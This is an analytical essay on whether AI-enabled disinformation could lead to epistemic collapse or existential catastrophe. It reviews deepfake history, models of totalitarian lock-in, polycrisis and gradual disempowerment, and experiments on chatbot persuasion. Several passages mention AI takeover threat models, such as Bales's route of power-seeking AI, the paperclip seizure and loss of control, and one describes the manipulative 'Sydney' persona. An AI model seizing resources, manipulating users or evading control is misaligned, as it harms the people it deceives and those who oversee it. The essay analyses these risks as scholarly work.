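Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that recordings have only ever provided knowledge through trust in other people. He compares them with instruments such as thermometers. Anyone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, usually without knowing who they are. Viewers of a recording likewise rely on a whole practice of filming, editing and publishing. Habgood-Coote quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who says that digital editing, though easy, did not destroy trust in news photographs, because news organisations considered manipulation unprofessional and punished it.

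On this account, deepfakes make recordings less reliable, as misleading edits and clips shown out of context already had, but they don't turn recordings into a new kind of evidence. Habgood-Coote also questions whether testimony needs an independent backstop, since people may be able to check several sources of testimony against one another.

He supports this with the history of faked photographs. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs that supposedly showed spirits, the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph from then on. Two years later Eugène Appert forged scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune. He photographed actors, replaced their heads with those of real Communards and pasted the figures onto pictures of the real streets. During the Spanish-American War, film-makers faked naval battles with toy boats. In 1898 an editor of a photography magazine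 wrote that everybody faked.

In a shorter essay, *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023), Habgood-Coote suggests that American illustrated newspapers of the 1880s and 1890s are perhaps the best historical model for the future that critics of deepfakes fear. According to the historian Andie Tucher, this period led photographers to debate what was acceptable. They developed norms against manipulation, and "faker" became an insult. The professional identity they based on these norms was later called photojournalism.

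Habgood-Coote therefore thinks that detection software gets too much attention. He suggests removing the financial incentives for deepfake pornography, taking down open-source deepfake tools and making "deepfake" a term of criticism, as "faker" was. Internet users have sometimes enforced such norms themselves. In 2014 Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing to expose Twitter accounts whose owners were pretending to be Black. Habgood-Coote expects deepfakes to harm marginalised groups most, and he criticises proposals that defend established newspapers without addressing why people distrust them.

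### Whether the reply survives better forgeries

Part of the reply is out of date. Habgood-Coote pointed out that most deepfakes were crude, citing a forged 2022 video of Ukraine's president in which the head sat off-centre on the neck. Convincing forgeries then required large sets of images, considerable skill and often a good impersonator. By December 2025, a specialist quoted in Biometric Update's *Deepfakes, social engineering working together to break human judgment* was telling people not to assume they could detect a fake by eye or ear. Taking down a few specialised tools would also achieve less now that ordinary commercial systems can generate realistic people and voices.

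The argument about norms still holds, because it does not depend on anyone being able to spot a flaw in the picture. Harris, in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, argues that the strength of video evidence depends on who supplies it and on what the audience already believes. In the bribery example, when the chance of a forgery is 5%, an anonymous video should raise the viewer's confidence only to 35%. Suppose instead that a broadcaster investigates every video and stops 98% of forgeries without rejecting any genuine ones. The chance that it shows a forgery is then 0.1%, and a video on its news programme should again raise her confidence to 96%. This would be true even if the forgeries looked perfect, provided the broadcaster had other ways to check them.

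Viewers also judge videos by what they know about the people shown. RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023) describes a study that used a convincing deepfake of Vladimir Putin. A leading detection model put the chance that it was artificial at 8%, compared with 70% for the human participants, who could consider whether Putin would behave that way. Better image quality would not remove this clue. But it helps only when the audience knows the person and the behaviour is out of character, so it would be little use against a forged video of an unfamiliar local official.

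Another weakness of the comparison with the 1890s is that newspaper photographers belonged to a profession and had employers who could dismiss them, whereas neither constraint applies to an anonymous account run by software. Norms can therefore protect what a newspaper publishes much better than what circulates elsewhere. But newspapers also rely on bystanders to film many of the events they report. Journalists can compare bystanders' videos, but Harris concedes that AI could in principle produce any number of consistent videos of an event that never happened. Journalists would then have to find and question the people who claimed to have been there, which is slow and expensive. Genuine witnesses without connections to a trusted institution would find it harder to be believed.

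These are serious problems, but they amount to epistemic collapse only if people also stop trusting the institutions that do the checking. Harris acknowledges that people often trust the wrong sources. Some people rejected the footage of the Moon landing even though widely trusted broadcasters showed it, and a crude fake can deceive an audience that trusts whoever shares it. Realistic forgeries make distrust of institutions easier to justify, but they cannot explain all of it, since it existed before them.

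### Two possible end states

If trust in institutions collapsed, the result might be fragmentation, in which people hear many conflicting accounts and trust nobody to judge which is true. It might instead be uniform belief, in which people agree because one power controls everything they hear. Lin's description of a world where logic, truth and reality are "shattered" could fit either outcome, but most of the causes he lists, such as echo chambers and targeted propaganda, lead towards fragmentation.

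Uniform belief is a less obvious case of epistemic collapse, because people would agree on the facts. Suppose a world government announces that the harvest was good when it was bad, and nobody is allowed to dispute it. Society would then have an agreed answer but no way to correct it, so it could not reliably establish how much food it has.

### Could fragmentation last?

A condition can last for centuries without being permanent. Suppose a fragmented world has a 1% chance each year of beginning a lasting recovery. The chance that it is still fragmented is 37% after 100 years and less than 1% after 500. These numbers are invented, but they show that permanence requires something that keeps the chance of recovery extremely low for many centuries.

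Fragmentation might make an epistemic collapse permanent by damaging the means of repair. The norms of photojournalism worked because people could accept a finding that a photograph was fake. If half the public rejects any such finding, each side will call the other's evidence fake. The Consilience Project argues that arms races in propaganda end like those in conventional war, in mutually assured destruction. The comparison suggests that every side loses, but it does not show that the damage is permanent. Propagandists who had ruined everyone's credibility, including their own, would have some reason to change tactics.

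Photography took decades to recover from its period of widespread faking. The *New York World* expressed alarm about it in 1869, and Habgood-Coote dates the decline of manipulation to after the 1930s. This is only weak evidence that society could recover from a general epistemic collapse, because courts and universities kept working while photographers changed their habits.

Propaganda states are a harder test, since their governments corrupted many institutions at once. West Germany nevertheless had competitive elections and a free press within a few years of the Nazi defeat. But it recovered under occupation by countries whose institutions still worked, and a worldwide breakdown would leave no such countries. Recovery can also be reversed, as in Russia, where the state regained control of most television news after the freer years that followed the Soviet collapse.

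The best reason to expect recovery from fragmentation is that it doesn't require overthrowing anyone first. A city, a profession or a group of insurers can begin to keep reliable records, and others can copy them if the records prove useful. Mistakes about physical things also have harmful consequences, because a bridge built from false measurements may fall down. A voter who is wrong about an election result faces no such consequence, so political fragmentation could last much longer than confusion about engineering. But political fragmentation is also the kind least likely to be existential, because it would leave engineering and medicine largely intact.

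Permanent and drastic fragmentation is hard to rule out completely. Societies might repeatedly recover and break down again, and Bostrom counts an endless cycle of this kind as permanent stagnation. An endless cycle would require each recovery to fail before people learned how to prevent the next breakdown.

### Could uniform belief last?

A power that controlled all information could stop people from rebuilding independent institutions. In extracts from *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan 2008), posted on Econlib in 2005, the economist Bryan Caplan considers whether a worldwide government could hold such power for a very long time. He observes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's "thousand-year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet and Chinese regimes became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. If totalitarian regimes are inherently short-lived,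 he argues, they probably do not count as a global catastrophic risk. But if these regimes ended early by luck, later rulers might learn how to stay in power longer.

Caplan thinks that how long a totalitarian regime lasts depends mainly on succession. A founder eventually dies, and the next leader may be less committed. The regime could try to protect future leaders from foreign ideas, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its leaders without this risk. Caplan therefore sees the main dangers as technology that solves the problem of succession and political movement towards world government.

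In a passage he later quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admits that this involves guesswork. The figure covers every way such a government might arise, not just disinformation. A thousand years is also not permanent, since the Earth may remain habitable for a billion years. Such a regime would be an existential catastrophe only if it was likely to last far longer than a thousand years, or if it did damage that outlived it.

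New technology might help a totalitarian regime last longer. A chapter on nanotechnology in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), which also contains Caplan's chapter, warns that a state that knew its people's every movement would be more powerful than the most repressive regimes in history. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that past totalitarian regimes fell to outside forces, internal resistance or a gradual change in values. It suggests that AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons might soon remove these obstacles, although it rates the outcome as less likely than some other global catastrophes. An AI system that kept enforcing a dead founder's instructions could also solve the problem of succession that Caplan describes. The result might be lock-in, a situation that is practically impossible to reverse.

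Control over information also has drawbacks for the regime. A 2008 review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* highlights the claim that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters, though in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously. Officials who are afraid to report a crop failure may cause a famine, which may bring down the government.

Uniform belief is the more plausible of the two end states as a permanent catastrophe, but the regime would rely on police, armies and surveillance as well as disinformation. If it kept those other tools, it would remain a world dictatorship that nobody could remove, even after it stopped lying. Opponents could organise and publish their own accounts if the regime had only disinformation left. The danger therefore comes mainly from concentrated power, and this supports Lin's claim only to the extent that information warfare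 helps someone gain or keep that power.

Fragmentation could conceivably lead to uniform belief. People tired of endless dispute might welcome an authority that promised to decide what was true, and a worldwide breakdown might lead them to ask for a worldwide authority. Caplan warns that turning to world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could open the way to totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat. But countries that could not agree on basic facts would probably struggle to agree on who should decide them. A would-be world government might have to conquer them instead, and its success would then depend far more on military power than on disinformation.

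## How disinformation could contribute to an existential catastrophe

A temporary breakdown in society's shared ways of establishing what is true could still lead to an existential catastrophe if a deadly virus or nuclear crisis arose during it. Several researchers have proposed models of how this might happen. The models differ on where disinformation enters and what causes the irreversible damage, and none includes an estimate of how likely its scenario is.

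### From social media to pandemics and climate change

In 2022 Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen examined AI that already existed or was clearly on the way, rather than hypothetical superintelligent machines. They drew a graph with arrows running from this AI, through its effects on society, to six sources of existential risk, including nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and a future AI with human-level abilities and the wrong goals.

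AI affects social media in two ways. People use it deliberately to target particular groups with false stories, and it also causes harm that nobody intends, such as when recommendation systems keep showing people what they already agree with. In practice, the two effects reinforce each other. During its 2016 campaigns, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation, used Facebook's feed algorithm to build large groups of like-minded users and then gradually made them more receptive to disinformation.

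Social media could worsen pandemics and environmental risks, because both depend on how millions of people behave. A country will struggle to cut its emissions if its voters and politicians disagree about whether the climate is in danger. Social media could also lead to bad political decisions, which are a general risk factor. If voters become polarised, their representatives may refuse to compromise, and a parliament that cannot pass laws will cope badly with any danger, including those AI does not cause, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

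In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's graph, no arrow runs directly from social media to nuclear weapons or uncontrolled AI. The specific arrows to those risks start from rivalry between states, which could lead to war or to developers skipping safety work in an arms race. Disinformation therefore contributes to them only by making governments worse at making decisions in general. Elsewhere, the paper lists nuclear war with pandemics and climate change as a danger that the public's collective action can directly affect. The graph seems more accurate, because stopping an epidemic requires millions of people to cooperate, whereas a few officials can start or stop a nuclear war. Someone might deceive those officials with a forged report of an attack, but that would not require a confused public.

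The arrows also allow a crude ranking, since an effect of AI linked to many risks may matter more than one linked to few. Rivalry between states ranks first because it is linked to five of the six risks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call such deductions "speculative at best", and rightly, because the arrows don't show how large each effect is. The graph helps researchers decide where to look for an effect of disinformation, but it isn't evidence that the effect is large.

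### Small harms and a trigger

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two pathways by which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive pathway, one extremely capable system causes it abruptly. Her example is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI told to make paperclips. The AI seizes computers and factories to make more paperclips, each seizure makes the next easier, and nothing in society is strong enough to stop it.

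In the accumulative pathway, many ordinary AI systems cause limited harms in different parts of society, and these harms gradually make society less able to recover from shocks. Eventually, a shock that a more resilient society would have survived causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but together change the climate. Conditions may improve for a while, but the overall trend is towards fragility.

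She divides the process into four stages, which she takes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A hypothetical rumour about a city's water supply can illustrate them:

1. Perturbation: somebody posts a forged recording in which an engineer admits that the water is poisonous.
2. Propagation: automated accounts and news services repeat it, shops run out of bottled water, and hospitals fill with worried people.
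3. Amplification: the city denies the story, but residents who already distrust the city treat the denial as evidence of a cover-up. Every new denial makes the rumour stronger.
4. Catastrophic transition: trust falls so low that the city can no longer issue a warning anyone will obey, even when the danger is real.

The last stage involves a threshold, which Kasirzadeh compares to the point at which a glass under increasing pressure shatters. If trust in institutions has such a threshold, a society could absorb years of disinformation with little visible damage and then suddenly lose its ability to respond. If trust instead declines gradually and can recover, the danger is smaller and easier to see coming. Kasirzadeh argues that a threshold is possible but offers no measurements of trust that would show one exists.

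#### The 2040 scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative pathway with a story set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Each successful deception makes its victim easier to deceive again, and AI assistants adapt their persuasion to each person's reactions. Institutions that used to authenticate documents can no longer tell real ones from synthetic ones. Forgers also imitate friends and relatives, so people cannot trust private messages either.

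In this scenario, automation has also eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one. Governments watch their citizens constantly. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to make more dangerous pathogens.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack disables power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash and people riot. The years of disinformation have their main effect only at this point, as divided and suspicious populations obstruct efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

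Disinformation makes recovery from this catastrophe harder but does not start it, and the scenario doesn't specify how much harder. Three continents without electricity, a market crash and mass unemployment might well cause riots even if people were perfectly informed. To isolate the effect of disinformation, one would have to imagine the same cyberattack with a trusting public and ask whether civilisation recovers. Kasirzadeh doesn't do this, since her aim is to show how several harms could combine.

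The collapse also has to be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can now spread worldwide, but poor evidence that the damage would last, because the same connected world developed vaccines and reopened its economies. In her reply, she does not explain why the survivors could not eventually rebuild.

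### Harms that weaken the response to other harms

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives a more specific account of how the harms combine. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales assumes, fairly conservatively, that many governments and companies still share power, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has insatiable goals like those of the paperclip machine. The argument has three parts.

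HARMS is the claim that AI will cause several distinct kinds of damage. Bales's list includes cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power, though the claim does not require all of them to occur. Bales accepts that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far, but thinks this could change as AI improves.

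The interaction claim is that the harms together would do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that disinformation alone would do 10 units of damage and a wave of cyberattacks alone would do 20. If the two together would do 60, because people who believe false stories about the attacks ignore instructions for dealing with them, the interaction accounts for the extra 30.

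CATASTROPHE is the claim that the combined harm could be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

Most of the work falls on INTERACTION. Bales could have argued for it pair by pair, but instead looks for harms that weaken a society's general capacity to respond, since these would aggravate every other problem. There are four of them:

- Unemployment and inequality undermine the social contract. People who feel shut out of the elite try to overthrow it, and the unrest weakens the state.
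- Repeated emergencies exhaust the people and institutions that respond to them. In Britain COVID-19 left the health service with little spare capacity at its peaks.
- Wealth insulates the elite. People with private hospitals and gated communities notice less of the damage, and they hold much of the power to stop it.
- Disinformation and very rapid change degrade the epistemic environment. People believe false things, distrust good sources and live in separate information bubbles, so they cannot agree on what the problem is.

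Even a government with enough money, staff and goodwill could fail in a degraded epistemic environment, because none of these helps much if nobody agrees on what has gone wrong. A degraded epistemic environment can also form a feedback loop with the other harms. Bales suggests that disinformation could make a society function worse and so raise unemployment, which would alienate people and make them more susceptible to disinformation. The total damage depends on how much each round adds. If each round added half as much damage as the one before, the total would never exceed twice the original harm, but if each added as much as the last, the damage would keep growing until something else stopped it.

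#### Three routes to permanence

Bales describes three ways in which a polycrisis could destroy humanity's long-term potential. In the first, power becomes extremely concentrated. A few people or countries get most of the benefits of AI, autonomous weapons and surveillance protect them from opposition, and disinformation makes it harder for existing institutions to intervene, for example with laws against monopolies. If the powerful keep their position for long enough, most people permanently lose the chance of a much better future.

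Another possibility is a systemic loss of control, in which companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI because their rivals do. The systems pursue narrow interests, or targets that are easy to measure, such as national income instead of wellbeing. People would then struggle to identify the cause of the resulting problems and agree on a remedy, partly because reliable information was already hard to find.

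The last route is a takeover by AI systems that seek power. Bales claims that an attempt would be more likely to succeed during a polycrisis, when society is slower to recognise the danger and to agree on a response, but adds no new argument that AI would make such an attempt. In a footnote, Bales mentions that a weakened society would also be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war, which is the mechanism Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe.

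These routes explain why a catastrophe could be permanent better than the 2040 scenario does, because each ends with somebody or something in control that could prevent a recovery. But disinformation only helps to bring these outcomes about and would not make them last, as with the totalitarian world government that Caplan considers.

Bales's model also doesn't depend on disinformation. If all AI-generated disinformation disappeared, inequality, exhaustion and elite inaction would remain, and any of these might weaken society enough for the argument to hold. A person could therefore accept everything Bales claims and still think disinformation is a minor part of the problem. Bales tentatively advises focusing on preventing concentrated power and protecting society's ability to deal with its problems thoughtfully and cooperatively. Work on disinformation would fall under the second aim, along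 with much else.

### Culture that no longer depends on people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could gradually lose its influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI seizing power. Disinformation matters mainly to their argument about culture, a term they use for beliefs, values and practices as well as art and media.

In one argument, ideas such as recipes, religions and conspiracy theories compete to be adopted and passed on. Until now, they have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear when their communities lost out to others, which limited how destructive a lasting ideology could be. AI could remove this limit if it took over writing, recommending and eventually even consuming culture. An idea that spread easily among machines could then persist however much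 it harmed people.

An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In 2023 users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them. These texts became training data for later models, so the persona could survive without anyone finding it useful. Even models from other companies will now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

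Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI-enabled disinformation may develop faster than what they call cultural antibodies, a society's shared awareness of new dangers and how to handle them. People slowly learned about spam, online radicalisation and crude propaganda bots, but they have had little time to learn about highly realistic deepfakes and very clever bots. The norms against faked photographs that Habgood-Coote describes were one such defence, and they took decades to form. If AI can test and refine thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory while people are still learning to recognise the danger, the defences may always come too late.

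Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect faster attacks, but these are dangerous only if defences do not keep pace. AI might also help people spot a false story, trace its origin and explain the trick to others within hours.

In the milder outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, human culture flourishes but loses its importance. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists produce remarkable work and reach wide audiences while their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer understand or benefit from the culture around them, or networks of AI systems mobilise them for ideological battles they barely grasp.

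Little of this requires anyone to lie. An AI companion that never said anything false could still replace the friends and teachers who used to shape a person's values. Disinformation would speed up the process, but it could happen without any deepfakes. Losing influence over culture would not be enough by itself, since people who still controlled their governments and most of the economy could restrict the AI systems that were displacing them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore rely on losses of influence over culture, government and the economy reinforcing one another. If that happened and nobody could reverse it, the lock-in would itself be an existential catastrophe, even without a virus or a war.

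### A worked example

If disinformation slightly raises several large risks, the combined increase can be greater than a tiny risk that disinformation causes a catastrophe directly. Whether it is greater depends on how much disinformation raises each risk.

Suppose that over the next century the chance of an existential catastrophe is 2% from an engineered pandemic, 1% from nuclear war, 0.5% from climate change and 4% from loss of control over AI. Suppose also that the four risks are independent. The chance that at least one of these catastrophes happens is then

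1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.96) = 7.33%

Now suppose that public coordination fails, meaning governments and citizens can no longer agree on what is happening and act together, and that this raises each of the four risks by 5% in relative terms. The pandemic risk, for example, would rise from 2% to 2.1%. The total would rise by about 0.36 percentage points, to 7.68%.

As in the example of the thirty-year breakdown, AI-enabled disinformation accounts for only part of that increase. If it raises the chance of a failure by 10 percentage points, say from 20% to 30%, it adds a tenth of 0.36 percentage points to the total risk. This is about 0.036 percentage points, or roughly one chance in 2,800.

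For comparison, suppose there is a 0.01% chance that AI-enabled disinformation causes an epistemic collapse severe and lasting enough to be an existential catastrophe in itself. The table shows how the comparison changes with the assumed increase in the four risks.

| Relative increase in each risk when coordination fails | Total risk when coordination fails | Risk added by AI-enabled disinformation | Size compared with the direct risk |
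|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.40% | 0.007% | 0.7 times |
| 5% | 7.68% | 0.036% | 3.6 times |
| 10% | 8.04% | 0.071% | 7 times |
| 50% | 10.86% | 0.353% | 35 times |

The indirect risk is larger than the direct one if the assumed increase is above about 1.4%. Nobody can currently tell a 1% increase in the risk of human extinction from a 10% increase, so the example doesn't establish which risk is larger. It does show why someone who thinks a permanent epistemic collapse is almost impossible might still worry about disinformation.

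Other assumptions matter nearly as much. If failed coordination makes only pandemics worse, the 5% increase adds about 0.0095%, slightly less than the direct risk. For someone who thinks loss of control over AI is impossible, the original figure of 0.036% falls by about half. Failed coordination might even reduce some risks, because a society that cannot coordinate might fail to build the most dangerous technologies, or build them later.

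#### Prevention and recovery

The example treats each catastrophe as a single event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis by Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki dated October 2026, separates the disaster from the failure to recover. In their notation,

P(E) = p(1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe and p is its probability. E is extinction, an irreversible collapse or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Q is the probability of avoiding E if C happens. The last term covers cases where E happens without C, as in gradual disempowerment.

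Disinformation could raise p by hampering prevention and lower Q by hampering recovery. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that p is 10% and Q is 95%. The risk of a disaster without recovery is then 0.5%. If failed coordination raises p to 11% and lowers Q to 94%, the risk becomes 0.66%, nearly a third higher, although each input moved by only one percentage point. Most of the increase comes from the change in Q, because when recovery is already very likely, a small drop in its probability is a large relative increase in the chance of failure.

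In the 2040 scenario, disinformation causes damage after the disaster, while in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's pandemic example it affects the response as the disaster unfolds. An estimate of disinformation's effect on pandemics or wars is therefore incomplete unless it also covers the aftermath.

### Objections to the risk-factor argument

The objection that almost anything bad counts as a risk factor applies more to some parts of these models than to others. The claim that polarisation harms political decisions could equally be made about many other social problems. The claim about pandemics is more informative because it specifies which behaviour disinformation would change and which disease would spread as a result. Evidence that disinformation does not affect vaccination rates would weaken that claim.

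The complaint also matters less when deciding what to do. A government with a fixed budget needs to know how much risk it can remove by countering disinformation and how much by spending the same money on vaccines or nuclear diplomacy. Even if disinformation is a risk factor, countering it could reduce risk less than the alternatives, since better vaccines would reduce the risk from a pandemic whether or not the public was well informed.

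The length of the causal chain is a more serious difficulty. AI has to increase the amount of disinformation that people see. Those people have to believe it, or stop believing reliable sources, and they have to act differently as a result. Their actions have to make some disaster worse, and that disaster has to become unrecoverable. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 33% chance. At 50% each, the chance is 3%. Even strong evidence for the early steps does not raise the probability that the last one follows from them.

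Kasirzadeh answers a similar objection, that her model is too complex to be useful for prediction, by calling the complexity an advantage. She thinks it would direct researchers towards monitoring how harms interact and finding early signs of instability, and she recommends simulating the process on a computer. A realistic model may be more useful than a simple, misleading one, but complexity does not make the outcome more probable, and a simulation needs numbers for the same uncertain steps. A better reply is that many chains of events could lead to a catastrophe, so the failure of one does not guarantee safety. This helps only if the chains rest on different assumptions. Chains that all assume disinformation changes behaviour on a large scale would all fail if that assumption were wrong.

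Bales replies only that the scenario is plausible enough to deserve study. Similarly, NASA engineers examine how a space mission could fail without first proving that it will. Plausibility is a good reason to investigate disinformation, but not to rank it above dangers for which there is better evidence.

#### The missing benefits

These arguments cover only the harm that AI does. Bales says that the paper leaves out cases where AI does more to help, such as systems that detect disinformation or strengthen governments, because it is about scenarios in which things go badly wrong. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also say little about benefits and do not estimate the net effect.

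The choice is reasonable for a study of possible failures, but it means that the models can't be used as forecasts. In the worked example, AI-enabled disinformation raised the chance of failed coordination by 10 percentage points. Suppose AI also helps health agencies answer rumours quickly, translate warnings and identify coordinated fake accounts, lowering the chance of failure by 8 points. The net increase is then 2 points. With the same 5% effect on each risk, the addition to total risk falls from 0.036% to 0.007%, which is less than the assumed direct risk.

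Someone judging whether AI on balance endangers humanity needs the net figure, but the larger figure can be used to decide whether to fight disinformation, because a world with AI's benefits and no disinformation would be safer than a world with both.

#### Blaming the trigger

If a cyberattack blacks out three continents and civilisation collapses, it seems natural to blame the cyberattack. On this view, the risk-factor argument misattributes deaths from pathogens and weapons to disinformation.

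But if civilisation would have recovered from the blackout had people trusted one another, the distrust was necessary for the collapse. The attack was necessary too if the collapse would not have happened without it. Both can be necessary, just as a house may burn down only because someone dropped a match and the sprinklers were broken. Broken sprinklers don't start fires, but repairing them would have saved the house.

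The objection does expose a risk of double counting, which Bales warns about in a footnote. An analyst who attributes the whole loss to the attack and also attributes the whole loss to the distrust has counted it twice. In the worked example, the 0.036% that disinformation adds is already part of the totals for pandemics, war, climate change and AI. It should not be added to published estimates of those risks as a fifth risk unless the people who made the estimates assumed that the public coordinates well, and they rarely state what they assume about this.

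### Measuring coordination

The argument depends heavily on how much disinformation damages coordination, so it would help to measure that damage directly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends doing so, and warns against using the quantity of synthetic content as a sufficient measure of harm. One forged evacuation notice that sends people towards a flood could kill hundreds, while a million forged videos may do almost nothing if nobody believes them.

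The analysis describes coordination as the ability to organise resources. A country may keep its doctors, engines and food stores and still be unable to get them where they are needed, because officials cannot agree or the public ignores instructions. The analysis represents this ability as K but gives no scale for measuring it. It lists several components that researchers would need to examine separately: communication, working institutions, reliable information and practical coordination.

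It also proposes breaking an emergency into probabilities that people can study, such as the chance of detecting a danger in time to respond and the chance that the response then succeeds. Suppose a health agency normally detects 90% of outbreaks in time and contains 80% of those, so it stops 72% of all outbreaks. If false reports lower both rates by 10 percentage points, to 80% and 70%, it stops only 56%, and the share that escapes rises from 28% to 44%. These numbers are invented, but an agency could collect real ones from its records and emergency exercises.

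Researchers could apply the same idea to other institutions. They might record how many households obey a genuine evacuation order while a forged one is circulating, or how long hospitals take to agree on patient numbers after someone publishes false figures. They would need a comparison without the forgeries, because people also ignore warnings when they are tired, poor or unable to travel. They would also have to check whether apparently separate safeguards depend on the same thing. If a city publishes its warnings, corrections and fact-checks on one platform, all three would fail if the platform failed or the public stopped trusting it.

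Measurements like these could replace some of the invented figures, especially those for the early steps of the causal chain, but not all of them. According to the analysis, recovery from local incidents does not directly show how likely a civilisation is to recover from a worldwide one, because a flooded city can usually get help from the cities around it.

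## What controlled experiments show

Disinformation can weaken the response to a pandemic or a war only if people believe it, or stop believing good sources, and then act differently. Experiments can test these early steps. Researchers randomly assign people either to talk with a persuasive chatbot or to join a control group, then compare the two groups' answers. Because the assignment is random, the chatbot probably caused any large difference between the groups.

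Controlled experiments can show whether AI changes beliefs, whether the change lasts, whether false claims persuade as well as true ones, and whether the existence of fakes makes people distrust genuine evidence. They can't test the later steps of the argument, such as epistemic collapse, because researchers can't randomly assign whole countries to treatment and control groups.

### Changing opinions

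Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

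Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in computing power added only about 1.6 points. A company's adjustments after a model's initial training could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by about three points.

Conversation also persuades people more than a written message does. In the version accepted by *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and that a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more than the message did.

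In these experiments, tailoring the argument to the listener added only 0.43 points on average, although many warnings about AI, including Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, give personalised propaganda a large role. But the models knew only each person's opinion on the issue, the reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* predicts that future systems will remember a user's preferences and past conversations over long periods, and nobody knows how much more persuasive that would make them.

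A propagandist might not need a leading company's best model. Hackenburg and colleagues paired a small open model with a second system that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o. But the second system was a version of GPT-4o, so the small model still had help from a large one.

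Opinions about famous politicians are harder to move. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature*. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. The effect was stronger on people who opposed that candidate. Polskie Radio reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris.

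Hause Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before national elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 participants, according to Scientific American. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the shifts there reached 10 points in many cases. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Nature* and the *Science* papers, pointed out that Americans already knew their candidates well. The effect was also above 10 points in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. If people are easiest to persuade about things they know little about, a chatbot might influence beliefs about a new virus more than beliefs about Donald Trump, but none of these experiments tested that.

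It is less clear whether chatbots persuade better than existing media. Polskie Radio puts the American effects at roughly four times those of video adverts in earlier elections, but this compares results from separate experiments. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports a direct comparison with 5,267 people, some of whom talked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet while others watched a campaign advert of 30 to 60 seconds. The topics were immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The adverts were 0.001 percentage points more persuasive, which is effectively a tie. A direct comparison is normally better evidence because both groups answer the same questions at the same time, but this one covered only three issues, and a different advert might have done better or worse.

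### Contests with expert persuaders

Comparing AI with skilled people better shows whether it adds anything to older propaganda. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with a human or an AI without being told which. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten British policies. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

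The human persuaders had strong incentives. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

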